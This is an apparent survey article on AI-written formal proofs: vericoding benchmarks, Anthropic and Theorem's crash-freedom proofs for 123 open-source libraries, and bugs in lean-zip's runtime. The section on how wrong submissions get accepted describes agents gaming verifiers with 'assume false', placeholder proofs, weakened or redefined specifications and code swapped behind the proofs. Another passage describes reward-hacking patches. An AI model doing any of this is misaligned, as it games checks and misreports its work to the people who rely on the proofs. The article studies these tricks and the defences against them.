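The second program can also be an earlier version of the first. Becker and colleagues generate tests that pass on the existing code at Meta and fail on a proposed change. A failure may mean that the change introduced a bug, or that it altered the behaviour as intended. In autumn 2025 they asked 41 engineers whether the new behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of these bugs would have caused serious failures. Most of the alerts were false alarms, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss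 one.

Two programs that share a mistake will agree on the wrong answer. If two sorting functions both drop repeated values, comparing their outputs will not reveal the bug, whatever list they are given. Anthropic's grader likewise could not detect a bug that remained after the fix, since both versions would return the same wrong result. Code from language models may be especially prone to this, because a model that writes both programs from the same vague request can easily misread it the same way twice.

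### What a trillion runs leave out

Consider a function that sorts lists of exactly four 32-bit whole numbers. It has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible inputs. A trillion runs, each on a different list, would cover

10¹² / (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁷

of them. At a million runs per second this takes about twelve days, and covering every input would take roughly 10²⁵ years.

Testing works better than this fraction suggests, because many inputs can trigger the same fault. A list of four random 32-bit numbers has six pairs, so the probability that it contains a repeat is about 6/2³², or 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. About 1,400 of a trillion random lists would therefore expose the function that drops repeats. The same trillion lists would almost certainly miss a fault that affects only one particular list.

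More generally, if a fault affects a fraction *p* of the inputs that the generator produces, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). After a trillion runs without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3 × 10⁻¹². Halving that bound takes twice as many runs. Theorem Labs likewise notes that the effort required for ordinary testing grows in proportion to the rarity of the bug.

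The bound holds only for inputs drawn the way the generator draws them, and an attacker will search for the rare inputs that fail. It also covers only faults that the oracle can recognise. A proof removes the first limit but not the second. This is true even when its theorem comes from an existing fuzz test, as in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which covers 123 open-source libraries.

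In the December 2026 benchmark, people identified and fixed the 21 bugs, and a machine then compared the outputs of the old and fixed versions, but nobody checked whether the language model's reasoning was right. For the Python packages, a machine tested the properties, and people reviewed 50 sampled reports and the 21 with the top score, leaving most of the 984 reports unreviewed. At Meta, ACH confirmed that each new test distinguished the original code from the mutant, and engineers judged whether a sample of the tests was useful, but no step established that the original code was correct.

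## Writing code and its proof together: the vericoding benchmarks

Proving seL4 correct took years of expert work. In *vericoding*, a language model receives a specification and writes both the program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term as a counterpart to vibe coding.

### From a specification to an accepted proof

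Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate Dafny with a function that adds the whole numbers from 0 to *n*. In a version with different names, the user supplies three lines:

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
```

The word `requires` marks the precondition and `ensures` the postcondition. The language model may not change either. Suppose it writes this body:

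```
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The code is correct. For *n* = 4 it returns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, which equals 4 × 5 / 2. Dafny still rejects it, reporting that it could not prove the postcondition. Dafny cannot run the loop for every possible *n*, so it reasons about one arbitrary pass. After the loop ends, all Dafny can assume about the variables the loop changed is that the invariant holds and the loop condition is false. Here that implies *k* = *n* but does not constrain `total`.

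The language model reads the error and adds a second invariant:

```
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
```

Dafny can now complete the proof:

- Before the first pass, `k` and `total` are both 0, so the equation holds.
- A pass adds *k* + 1 to the total, and *k*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1) = (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2. This is the same formula with *k* one larger.
- After the last pass *k* = *n*, which turns the invariant into the postcondition.

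It also has to establish that the loop ends, which is easy here because *n* − *k* shrinks with every pass.

Finding the invariant is the hard step because it has to satisfy all three conditions at once. The statement `total >= 0` holds throughout but is too weak to imply the postcondition. The statement `total == n * (n + 1) / 2` implies the postcondition but is usually false before the first pass. The statement `total != 4` also holds throughout, but it fails because Dafny checks the loop body from every state that the invariants allow, including states the program never reaches. One of these is *k* = 2 with a total of 1, from which the next pass would make the total 4.

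In this example the invariant is the postcondition with *k* in place of *n*, but most loop invariants are not so easy to find. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) measured the proofs that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for a set of translated Rust programs. The largest tenth of the theorems accounted for 48.5% of all proof steps, and judging by their names, most of these theorems concerned loops, recursion and invariants.

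Breen and colleagues automate the cycle of attempt, error and repair, with up to 20 attempts per task. In June 2026 they tested this on 250 competition problems with specifications in Dafny. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt and 56.4% with the repair cycle.

### The 2025 benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. The sources include older verification benchmarks, programming exercises, the documentation of NumPy and routines for arithmetic on very large numbers. The researchers deleted any existing code and proofs and had language models translate many of the specifications from one language to another. After checks on compilation, formatting and quality, 10,868 tasks remained. Most ask for a single function, and a solution typically takes fewer than 100 lines.

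Nine language models, all from 2025, had five attempts at each task (ten for the large-number arithmetic) and saw the error messages from their failed attempts. Together they solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any one model succeeded. The Lean figure excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, which the researchers scored separately. The best scores for a single model were lower, at 67.5% in Dafny for Claude Opus 4.1, and 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean for GPT-5.

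Several differences between the languages help explain the order. Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, and its solver finds many proof steps by itself. In Verus, the proof must also rule out calculations that overflow a fixed-width machine number. In Lean, the language model has to find the proof steps, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the Lean code it was trained on was mostly mathematics rather than programs.

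They also reran DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs in which the code and specification are complete and only the invariants and other hints are missing. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% of these in 2025, up from 68% for Claude 3 Opus in June 2024. The 2025 success rate was 96% if a program again counts as solved when any of several models solved it, but that is a less fair comparison with the 68% from a single model. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

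### The same 77 algorithms in three languages

The specifications in the 2025 benchmark differ from language to language, so a success in one may require much less than a success in another. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses expert-written specifications for 77 textbook algorithms, with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. It also adds a filter after verification, in which a language model judges whether the accepted code implements the requested algorithm.

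| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues (2025), any of nine language models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues (2025), best single language model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri (February 2026), Gemini 3 Flash, accepted by the verifier | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| The same, after the filter | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| AlgoVeri (February 2026), GPT-5.3 Codex, accepted by the verifier | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
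| The same, after the filter | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Part of the drop from 2025 comes from reporting one language model at a time. The algorithms are also harder, because their correctness depends on global properties. A red-black tree, for example, stays balanced because every path from the root to the bottom contains the same number of black nodes. Proving that one rearrangement keeps the elements in order is fairly easy, but proving that a whole insertion preserves the balance requires an invariant about the entire tree. Graph algorithms often also need *ghost state*, variables that exist only for the proof, such as a record of the nodes already visited.

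The filter accounts for the rest. It removes solutions that trick the verifier, but also legitimate ones that use a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as a union-find structure (which keeps track of groups that merge) without the step that makes it fast. Such code fully satisfies the specification, so the verifier correctly accepted it. The filtered score therefore measures whether code follows the description as well as whether it is correct.

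Gemini 3 Flash had different problems in each language. In Dafny, it stopped making syntax errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on the logic, which nearly tripled its success rate. In Verus, it was still making syntax and type errors after 15 rounds, and in Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist.

### Scores from the second half of 2026

Newer language models are far better at writing the proof. In November 2026, Li and Wang tested eight coding agents on 159 Rust programs that an automatic tool had translated into Lean. The agents had to prove that the code met a human-written specification, and could change neither. With the same limit of 100 tool calls, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the programs, GPT-6 Sol 18.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 3.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 proved half of the 66 larger programs. The translation replaces rounded floating-point numbers with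 exact ones, so the proofs do not cover rounding errors in the Rust programs.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 software repositories rather than single functions, with 2,705 specifications in Lean. The agent has 90 minutes to write the code and all the proofs. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 on its extra-high reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed 27 of the 43 repositories, at an average cost of about $67 per attempted repository. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight repositories.

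One of the repositories is a savings contract for a blockchain, with 23 specifications. Every agent proved the same 17 and failed to prove the other six. The 17 each concern a single call, such as the rule that inserting a negative amount must fail. The other six concern every state that a sequence of calls can reach, so proving them requires an invariant that each call preserves, much like a loop invariant.

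### How a wrong submission gets accepted

All these scores depend on the checks that decide which proofs count once the verifier has accepted them. An agent can get incorrect code accepted without exploiting a bug in the verifier. In Dafny, `assume false` tells the verifier to take a falsehood as given, which makes every postcondition provable, just as an impossible precondition does. Breen and colleagues reject any file that contains `assume` or a marking that turns off verification or declares a statement true without proof.

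Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends, and Ye and colleagues normally accept only the three standard ones. This check rejected about 1.7% of results (368 of roughly 21,600, from eight runs of 2,705 specifications). Most of the rejected claims were true. The agents had used a command that runs compiled code to test every case of a finite claim, such as the claim that each of 58 characters is unchanged after encoding and decoding. Accepting such a proof requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, because the kernel never checks the individual cases.

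The same list exposes *placeholder proofs*. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles. Placeholders are common where a benchmark gives partial credit for unfinished work. In 2026 results from Stanford's VeriBench, every file from Codex with GPT-5.4 compiled, but its score for theorems proved without placeholders was 23.7%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 11.4% on the same measure.

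An agent may also weaken the statement it has to prove, for example by replacing the postcondition with `true`. Bursuc and colleagues prevent this by copying only the agent's own sections into a clean copy of the task, as do Ye and colleagues. Breen and colleagues instead check that all the original clauses are still present. That check alone would miss an added precondition, which also weakens a specification, so the language model's later review of the file for other tricks is important.

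An agent can change what a specification means without editing its text. For example, it can define "≤" for a number type so that it is always true, which makes any rule about order trivial to prove. Ye and colleagues use fixed rules and a language model to look for such definitions.

A repository for shortest paths contained a subtler trick. For the proofs, the agent had defined the function as "whatever answer the specification requires", which Lean allows even though nobody can run such a definition. The agent then attached an ordinary algorithm for running the program, so the proofs did not apply to the code that ran. Differential testing would have missed the problem, because the output matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs. The grader now rejects any implementation that uses this feature.

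None of these screens helps if the specification itself is too weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each combination of language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. The sample gave small sources the same weight as large ones, so the shares across the whole benchmark may differ. In these cases, the language models had correctly solved an easier task than the one intended, without cheating.

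*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from November 2026. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, largely because the worked example in the prompt had none either. The example instead listed test results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The 99.1% acceptance rate is therefore almost no evidence of whether the programs do what the exercises ask.

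The researchers' own pipeline requires each component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 14.8% failed on another. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or the translation into Rust. The language model also wrote the specifications, a problem that a later section covers.

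Benchmark builders have a few ways to find bad specifications in advance. For some of the hardest algorithms, Zhao and colleagues removed one clause at a time from the specification and showed that each removal would allow unwanted behaviour. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes running property-based tests on a specification before anyone writes code for it. Overstrict specifications are easier to expose, since an agent can sometimes prove that no program satisfies them. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents did this for 12 specifications in VERINA, a Lean benchmark with 189 tasks. Vero accepts such proofs as reports of errors in the benchmark, but no such proof exists for a specification that is merely too weak, because correct programs still satisfy it.

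### Real projects, where nobody supplies the specification

A high vericoding score is good evidence that a language model can find the proof once someone has written a precise specification for a self-contained piece of code. Most projects have no such specification, and writing one takes work. Preparing one repository for Vero took people several hours to a few days, even with language models drafting the translations. Specifications for real code also tend to be less tidy. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes SWE-Proof, a set of 500 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified. The specifications in SWE-Proof use each project's own concepts and often span several functions.

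VeriBench comes closer to the situation of a real project. The agent receives a Python file with a short description and some tests, and must write a Lean version, state the theorems that matter and prove them. The benchmark has 884 tasks, although the main scores rest on 176 evaluation units. The score is the cube root of three numbers multiplied together: the share of files that compile, the score for theorems proved without placeholders, and how well the theorems match those that a person wrote. For Codex with GPT-5.4 this gives

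(1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102)^(1/3) ≈ 0.29.

Because the numbers are multiplied, files that compile perfectly cannot make up for missing theorems. No system scored above 0.156 on the match. One task is to copy bytes into a buffer only if they fit. A theorem that merely restates what the function returns would miss the safety rule the check is meant to enforce.

The match is only an estimate, since a language model judged it and a separate automated check agreed only moderately with human ratings. The agents predate Claude Opus 5.5, so current ones may do better. Still, Codex got every file to compile but mostly failed to state the theorems that a person had considered important. This fits Tolmach and Klaus's argument that the bottleneck has moved to specifications.

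Users often want fast code, but specifications often omit speed. Breen and colleagues compiled their 127 verified solutions to easy and medium competition problems into Python and ran the original tests. None returned a wrong answer, but only 38 passed, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory. Part of the slowness came from Dafny's translation into Python, but the agents also had reason to choose code that was easy to prove correct over code that was fast. In five cases in Vero, an agent replaced a difficult reference algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. In these cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the reference code.

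For a project considering vericoding, a high benchmark score therefore mostly indicates that producing the proof will take a manageable amount of work. It gives little reason to trust the finished program until someone has checked that the specification covers what users need, including speed where that matters.

In the 2025 benchmark, a verifier checked every accepted proof and a script searched for known tricks. People inspected a small sample of the successes, but nobody read most of the specifications for the rest. In AlgoVeri, experts wrote the specifications and the verifiers checked the proofs, but only a language model judged whether the code used the requested algorithm. In VeriBench, Lean checked the files and people wrote the reference theorems, but nobody proved that an agent's theorems were equivalent to them.

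## Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The vericoding benchmarks supply a specification, but most software in daily use has never had one. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem reported a way to get specifications for existing software from fuzz tests that programmers had already written. They had Claude prove that the tests can never fail. The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, or "entry points", from 123 open-source libraries.

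All the libraries are enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. According to the admission rules quoted in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, OSS-Fuzz accepts established projects that matter for security, and considers how exposed they are to remote attacks and how many people depend on them. A bug in one of these libraries can therefore affect a lot of other software.

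### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test is a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For an image library, it might decode the bytes as an image and then release the memory.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the pipeline turns such a test into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. If the code is in C or C++, the compiler also inserts checks for memory errors and undefined behaviour.
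2. A tool combines the compiled program with formal models of the RISC-V processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel checks it.

For every library, the theorem is that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, under every memory layout and every response from Linux that the formal models allow. This rules out crashes, memory errors, failed assertions and infinite loops. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and raising it requires generating and proving a new theorem.

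The inserted checks are necessary because a C program that reads past the end of a buffer often doesn't crash, but reads whatever bytes are there and continues. AddressSanitizer, one of the two tools that supply the checks, marks the memory around each buffer as forbidden and stops the program if it touches that memory. The other tool, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, stops the program at operations whose behavior C doesn't define, such as signed integer overflow. A theorem about crashes therefore covers these errors too.

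Almost no program should crash, whatever its purpose, so the pipeline could use crash-freedom as a specification for 123 libraries without asking their developers what each one is for. But crash-freedom is a very weak specification. The sorting function that drops repeated values satisfies it, and so does the one that always returns an empty list.

Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. A test for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and assert that the output matches the original. A proof that this test never fails also proves the assertion for every input under the limit. Much about the library would still be unproven, including whether it makes data smaller, since code that copies its input unchanged would pass the test.

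### Why the theorem is about machine code

Leroy thought that the formal definitions of the languages were perhaps the most delicate part of what CompCert's users had to trust. A proof about machine code needs no formal definition of C. Users also don't have to trust the compiler, assembler or linker, because any crash these tools introduce is in the machine code that Claude has to prove crash-free.

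The program also contains the C library code it uses, so the proof covers that code too. Proofs about source code usually leave out such supporting code, which can have its own bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports a buffer overflow (covered in a later section) in the Lean runtime that a verified compression library runs on.

Another advantage, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is that one formal model of the processor works for programs in any language, whereas proofs about source code require a formal definition of each language.

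The automatic translation into a theorem also avoids a weakness of proof projects in which a language model describes the program, since the language model can leave out details such as an error path. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK in Lean and got 16 code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but note that this does not establish that the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the formal model and specification it was written for. In the Anthropic and Theorem project, the theorem contains the actual machine code, so it does not depend on a language model's description of the program.

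Three things remain in the trusted base, by Lim and colleagues' account:

- The fuzz test and the theorem have to express what people mean by correct.
- The formal models of RISC-V and Linux have to match real processors and real Linux.
- Rocq has to be sound, and so does the platform it runs on, including the OCaml compiler.

Keles still considers this a huge amount to trust, and thinks the formal models of the processor and Linux need extra validation. Conformance tests are one way to validate such models. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof, written by AI agents, about xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. The project ran test programs to compare its formal model of RISC-V with a reference implementation. It also used a Rocq command that lists every definition a theorem's statement depends on, so a reviewer has to read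 only those definitions and can skip the proofs.

The proof removes the need to trust the compiler only for the exact program that Claude verified. Someone who compiles the same library for a laptop, without the inserted checks, gets different machine code. They still have good reason to expect fewer crashes, because many of the bugs would have been in the source code. But the theorem doesn't cover the new program, and they are again relying on the compiler to be correct.

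### A hard proof or a real bug

Claude first tries to prove the theorem for the library as it is. No proof is possible if the library has a bug that the fuzz test can trigger, because the theorem is then false. The project found hundreds of bugs this way.

One of them was in a decompressor and requires an input of about 20 MB to trigger. Fuzzers mostly try much shorter inputs, because they can run more of them per second. A fuzzer that never generates an input above 1 MB cannot find this bug, however long it runs.

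A proof attempt can expose the bug without a 20 MB test input. As in Dafny, a proof about a loop needs an invariant that every pass preserves. For a decompressor, the invariant might be that the next write position lies inside the output buffer. Claude then has to show that an arbitrary pass keeps it there. If a size calculation goes wrong after 20 MB of data, that pass could be the one where it goes wrong, so Claude cannot prove the step.

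Claude then has to work out why it is stuck. The proof may be missing a fact, such as an upper limit on some counter that another part of the program enforces, in which case Claude can prove the limit, add it to the invariant and go on. If there is no such limit, the failed step gives a good indication of the state in which the program goes wrong, and Claude can look for an input that leads there. An input that crashes the program shows that it has a bug. If Claude finds no such input, the program may still be either correct or faulty, because the proof may simply be hard.

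When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then compiles the patched version and generates a new theorem, which Claude tries to prove.

Allowing Claude to patch the code also gives it an opportunity for reward hacking. For example, it could patch a decompressor to return immediately, whatever the input, so that it never crashes and is very easy to verify. The pipeline therefore penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. The project also logs and audits every patch. If Claude can prove that a patch changes the result only for inputs that used to crash the program, the patch has not removed anything useful.

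The final theorem is about the patched library. Anyone who runs an unpatched version still has the bugs, so the benefit to users depends on maintainers accepting the fixes.

The bugs include security vulnerabilities. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. OSS-Fuzz was already fuzzing these libraries, but Anthropic reports that some of the bugs Claude found had gone undetected for years.

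### What 180 million lines of proof cost

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, an average of about 750,000 lines per fuzz test. Reading them at one line per second for eight hours a day would take a person 17 years.

The proofs are much longer, relative to the code, than those that people wrote by hand:

| Project | Code | Proof | Ratio |
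|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009), written by people | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 per line of code |
| xv6 (2026), written by AI agents | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.27 million lines, without generated files | 190 per line of code |
| A typical program in the Anthropic and Theorem project (2026) | 18,000 RISC-V instructions | 600,000 lines | 33 per instruction |

The last ratio is based on instructions, and a line of C usually compiles to several of them. cJSON, a small library for reading JSON data, has about 4,000 lines of core code by Lim and colleagues' count. If its proof is the typical 600,000 lines long, there are about 150 lines of proof per line of source code. The comparison is rough because the compiled program also contains the inserted checks and code from the C library.

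Part of the difference arises because the proofs are about machine code, where one line of C becomes several steps that each need an argument. Claude also has little reason to be brief, since the proof checker handles a long proof as easily as a short one. The extra length doesn't reflect a stronger result, because the seL4 proof establishes that the seL4 kernel behaves as its specification prescribes, which is far more than the absence of crashes.

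The number of lines would have been decisive when people had to write them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) wrote that language models would make proofs much cheaper and so change the economics of verification, and the project supports him on that point. The xv6 proof took 102 days, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4, but the 102 days are calendar time and don't account for how many people and agents worked in parallel.

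A project now pays mostly for tokens, the units of text by which developers bill the use of language models. The token cost of a proof has fallen from one model to the next. Li and Wang found that Claude Opus 5.5 proved far more programs than Claude Opus 4.5 with the same limit on tool calls, which suggests how quickly the cost can fall. Even so, Lim and colleagues list token cost among the things that must come down before verification can be as routine as fuzzing.

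Keeping the proofs up to date will also take work. Each theorem is about one particular sequence of instructions, so a new release of the library, or even a new version of the compiler, produces a program that needs its own proof. Much of the code stays the same, and many libraries share components, so Lim and colleagues suggest reusing the proofs of those components.

### Checking zlib against its standard

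For a few programs, the project proved more than crash-freedom. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format.

This is a much stronger result, because a decompressor that always returned an empty file would never crash but would violate the standard. RFC 1950 requires compressed data to start with two header bytes that together form a number divisible by 31. The data must end with a checksum of the original data, which lets the decompressor detect many kinds of damage.

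Such a proof is possible because a standard, RFC 1950, describes what zlib should do. The standard is in English, so somebody still had to express it in a form that Rocq can check. A second document, RFC 1951, defines the compression method, and the strength of the result depends on how much of RFC 1951 the formal version includes. Most libraries have no comparable standard. A later section covers how to judge a full specification of this kind.

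The project also produced an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust, with a proof in Verus that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. Python has no official formal definition, so the proof alone could not show that the definition it used matches real Python. To test this, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 programs that gave different results turned out to be known edge cases.

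### A correct proof about a faulty library

Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object to using fuzz tests as specifications. A fuzz test usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library. A proof about the test covers only that sequence, but other programs may call the library in many other ways.

They illustrate this with a made-up library that reads data in pieces. Its central function, with different names, looks like this:

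```
size_t read_part(stream *s, char *out, size_t want) {
  if (s->pos >= s->size) return 0;
  if (want > s->size) want = s->size;
  memcpy(out, s->data + s->pos, want);
  s->pos += want;
  return want;
}
```

The variable `pos` records how much the caller has already read. The third line should prevent the function from reading past the end of the data, but it compares the request with the data's total size instead of the amount left.

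The fuzz test opens the data, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. On a first read, `pos` is 0, so the total size and the remaining size are equal and the mistake has no effect. The theorem is therefore true, and the pipeline can prove it. Suppose another program reads 64 bytes of data in two requests for 40 bytes each. The second request starts at position 40. Since the requested 40 bytes are fewer than the total of 64, the function doesn't shorten the request and reads up to position 80, 16 bytes past the end.

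Theorem had published the proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries by late October 2026. To see how common the problem might be, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of them, leaving out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which each have more than 2,000 public functions, and one that is really an application. The fuzz tests called 22.1% of the public functions on average. The share was 58.0% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON.

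These percentages count only the functions that the fuzz test calls directly. They don't measure the share of code that the proofs cover, because one such call may run a large part of the library. A high percentage wouldn't guarantee much either, because a test can call every function but in only one order. The researchers' own example has full coverage by this measure, and the proof still misses the bug.

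As a replacement, Lim and colleagues propose *verification harnesses*, which treat the input bytes as a list of instructions. In the example, each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and supplies an argument, so some input produces the two reads of 40 bytes. A proof that no input crashes the harness would then apply to every program that uses the library legally.

The word "legally" requires someone to decide which calls are allowed. If a program crashes because it reads from a stream after closing it, the bug is in the program, not the library, so the harness has to skip such calls. Crash-freedom for one fixed sequence of calls needs no statement of intent, but a claim about all users of a library must specify which uses are intended. In Lim and colleagues' workflow, language model agents extract the rules from the code and documentation and write them in temporal logic,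 a notation for statements about the order of events. People then compare the harness with the documentation. Lim and colleagues excluded OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because the harnesses would have been too long to review properly.

The new harnesses call 89.3% of the public functions on average, and fuzzing with them has already exposed new bugs. Proving them crash-free will be harder. Claude can follow a fixed sequence of calls one by one, but for arbitrary sequences it needs an invariant that describes every state the library can reach, such as "`pos` is never greater than `size`" in the example. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as a challenge and report no proofs for them. The agents in the Vero benchmark failed at a similar task, proving rules about every state of a savings contract.

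The theorems from Anthropic and Theorem are accurate within their scope, and Lim and colleagues do not dispute any of the proofs. They worry that people will think "verified" applies to the whole library. For the same reason, Keles wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the proved properties instead. He credits Anthropic and Theorem with stating the limits of their result.

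### The computers that people use

The formal model describes a single-threaded program running on a computer with one type of processor and a fixed amount of memory. The proofs do not cover hardware malfunctions, versions of Linux that behave differently from the model, or faults that arise when two threads change the same data.

Few people run these libraries under such conditions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most users have x86 or ARM processors. Their programs also usually load glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, when they start, whereas the verified programs have musl, a simpler C library, built in.

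Leip's post of 30 October 2026 describes a first step towards more common systems. The security companies Zellic and V12 built a formal model of x86 programs in Lean and proved a security property of a program with glibc built in. This is a large step because glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V before a C program begins its own work. For example, musl's function for comparing two strings has 14 instructions with 4 jumps, while the version that glibc selected on the test machine has 316 with 45 jumps.

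This proof assumes that the program runs on one specific processor and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. The theorem allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, although it restricts what the program may do before then. Like the Anthropic and Theorem proofs, it covers only a single thread and no dynamically loaded libraries.

Proofs about concurrent programs are also possible. The formal model behind the xv6 proof includes shared memory, interrupts and power failures. More effort could therefore probably remove the restriction to one thread, though xv6 is a small kernel and nobody has yet proved properties of concurrent code across more than a hundred libraries.

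The Rocq kernel verified proofs that 239 fuzz tests always exit normally on inputs under 64 MB, within the modelled environment. People wrote the libraries' original fuzz tests, and Claude's patches were audited as part of the project. Nobody proved that the libraries are safe when other programs call them differently than the fuzz tests do, or that the x86 and ARM versions in daily use never crash. For most of the libraries, nobody checked whether the results are correct.

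## Bugs underneath the proof: lean-zip and the Lean kernel

Anthropic and Theorem proved theorems about machine code so that nobody would have to trust the compiler or the supporting libraries. Most verified programs still depend on both. A Lean program also depends on a runtime, the code that manages memory and files while the program runs, and the only reason to trust its proofs is that the Lean kernel accepted them. In 2026, people found bugs in Lean's runtime, its compiled code and its kernel, often with the help of language models.

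### What the round-trip theorem covers

lean-zip is a compression library for Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so developers can keep a program and its proofs in the same project. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, names Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, as its author and Claude Code as a contributor, with about 660 sessions between February and April 2026. The library handles zlib and gzip, two formats built on a compression method called DEFLATE, as well as ZIP and tar archives.

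The main theorem concerns a round trip. For every string of bytes *d* shorter than one gigabyte, and every compression level *l*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

This is a strong statement about many inputs, but functions that merely copy their input satisfy it, just as they would pass a round-trip fuzz test. A pair in which `compress` reverses the bytes and `decompress` reverses them back also satisfies it. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish that files get smaller, or that any other program can read them. It also covers only the case where `decompress` receives an output of `compress`, but an attacker can send the library any bytes.

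Besides the round-trip proof, kirancodes lists proofs by the agents about DEFLATE, Huffman coding (which gives frequent symbols shorter codes) and the CRC32 checksum. As with Claude's zlib proof for Linux, how much these proofs add depends on how closely the formal description of DEFLATE follows the standard, RFC 1951. Such a description was the main contribution of Senjak's doctoral thesis (2018), which formalised the standard in Coq, tested the formalisation, and proved that a compressor is the inverse of the decompressor. Even full conformity with RFC 1951 would not guarantee smaller files, because DEFLATE lets a compressor store data uncompressed.

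A later version of the theorem gives the decompressor a maximum output size and replaces the one-gigabyte limit with the condition that *d* is smaller than this maximum. The maximum can protect against "zip bombs", small files that expand until they use up the machine's resources. But a decompressor that ignored the maximum would also satisfy this theorem, which covers only data that fits. Ruling out zip bombs requires a second theorem, that the output never exceeds the maximum.

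### 105 million runs and two bugs

kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend to see what the proofs had missed. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it believed to be correct. He also removed the optional links to the existing C zlib library, because the proofs don't apply to that code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of lean-zip, using AddressSanitizer and similar tools to detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

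In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory error in lean-zip's own code. They did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime and a way to crash lean-zip with a small ZIP file.

The overflow is in the function that reserves memory for arrays of bytes. An array of *n* bytes needs 24 extra bytes for bookkeeping, so the function computes 24 + *n*. On a 64-bit machine this sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the result is

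24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) − 2⁶⁴ = 23.

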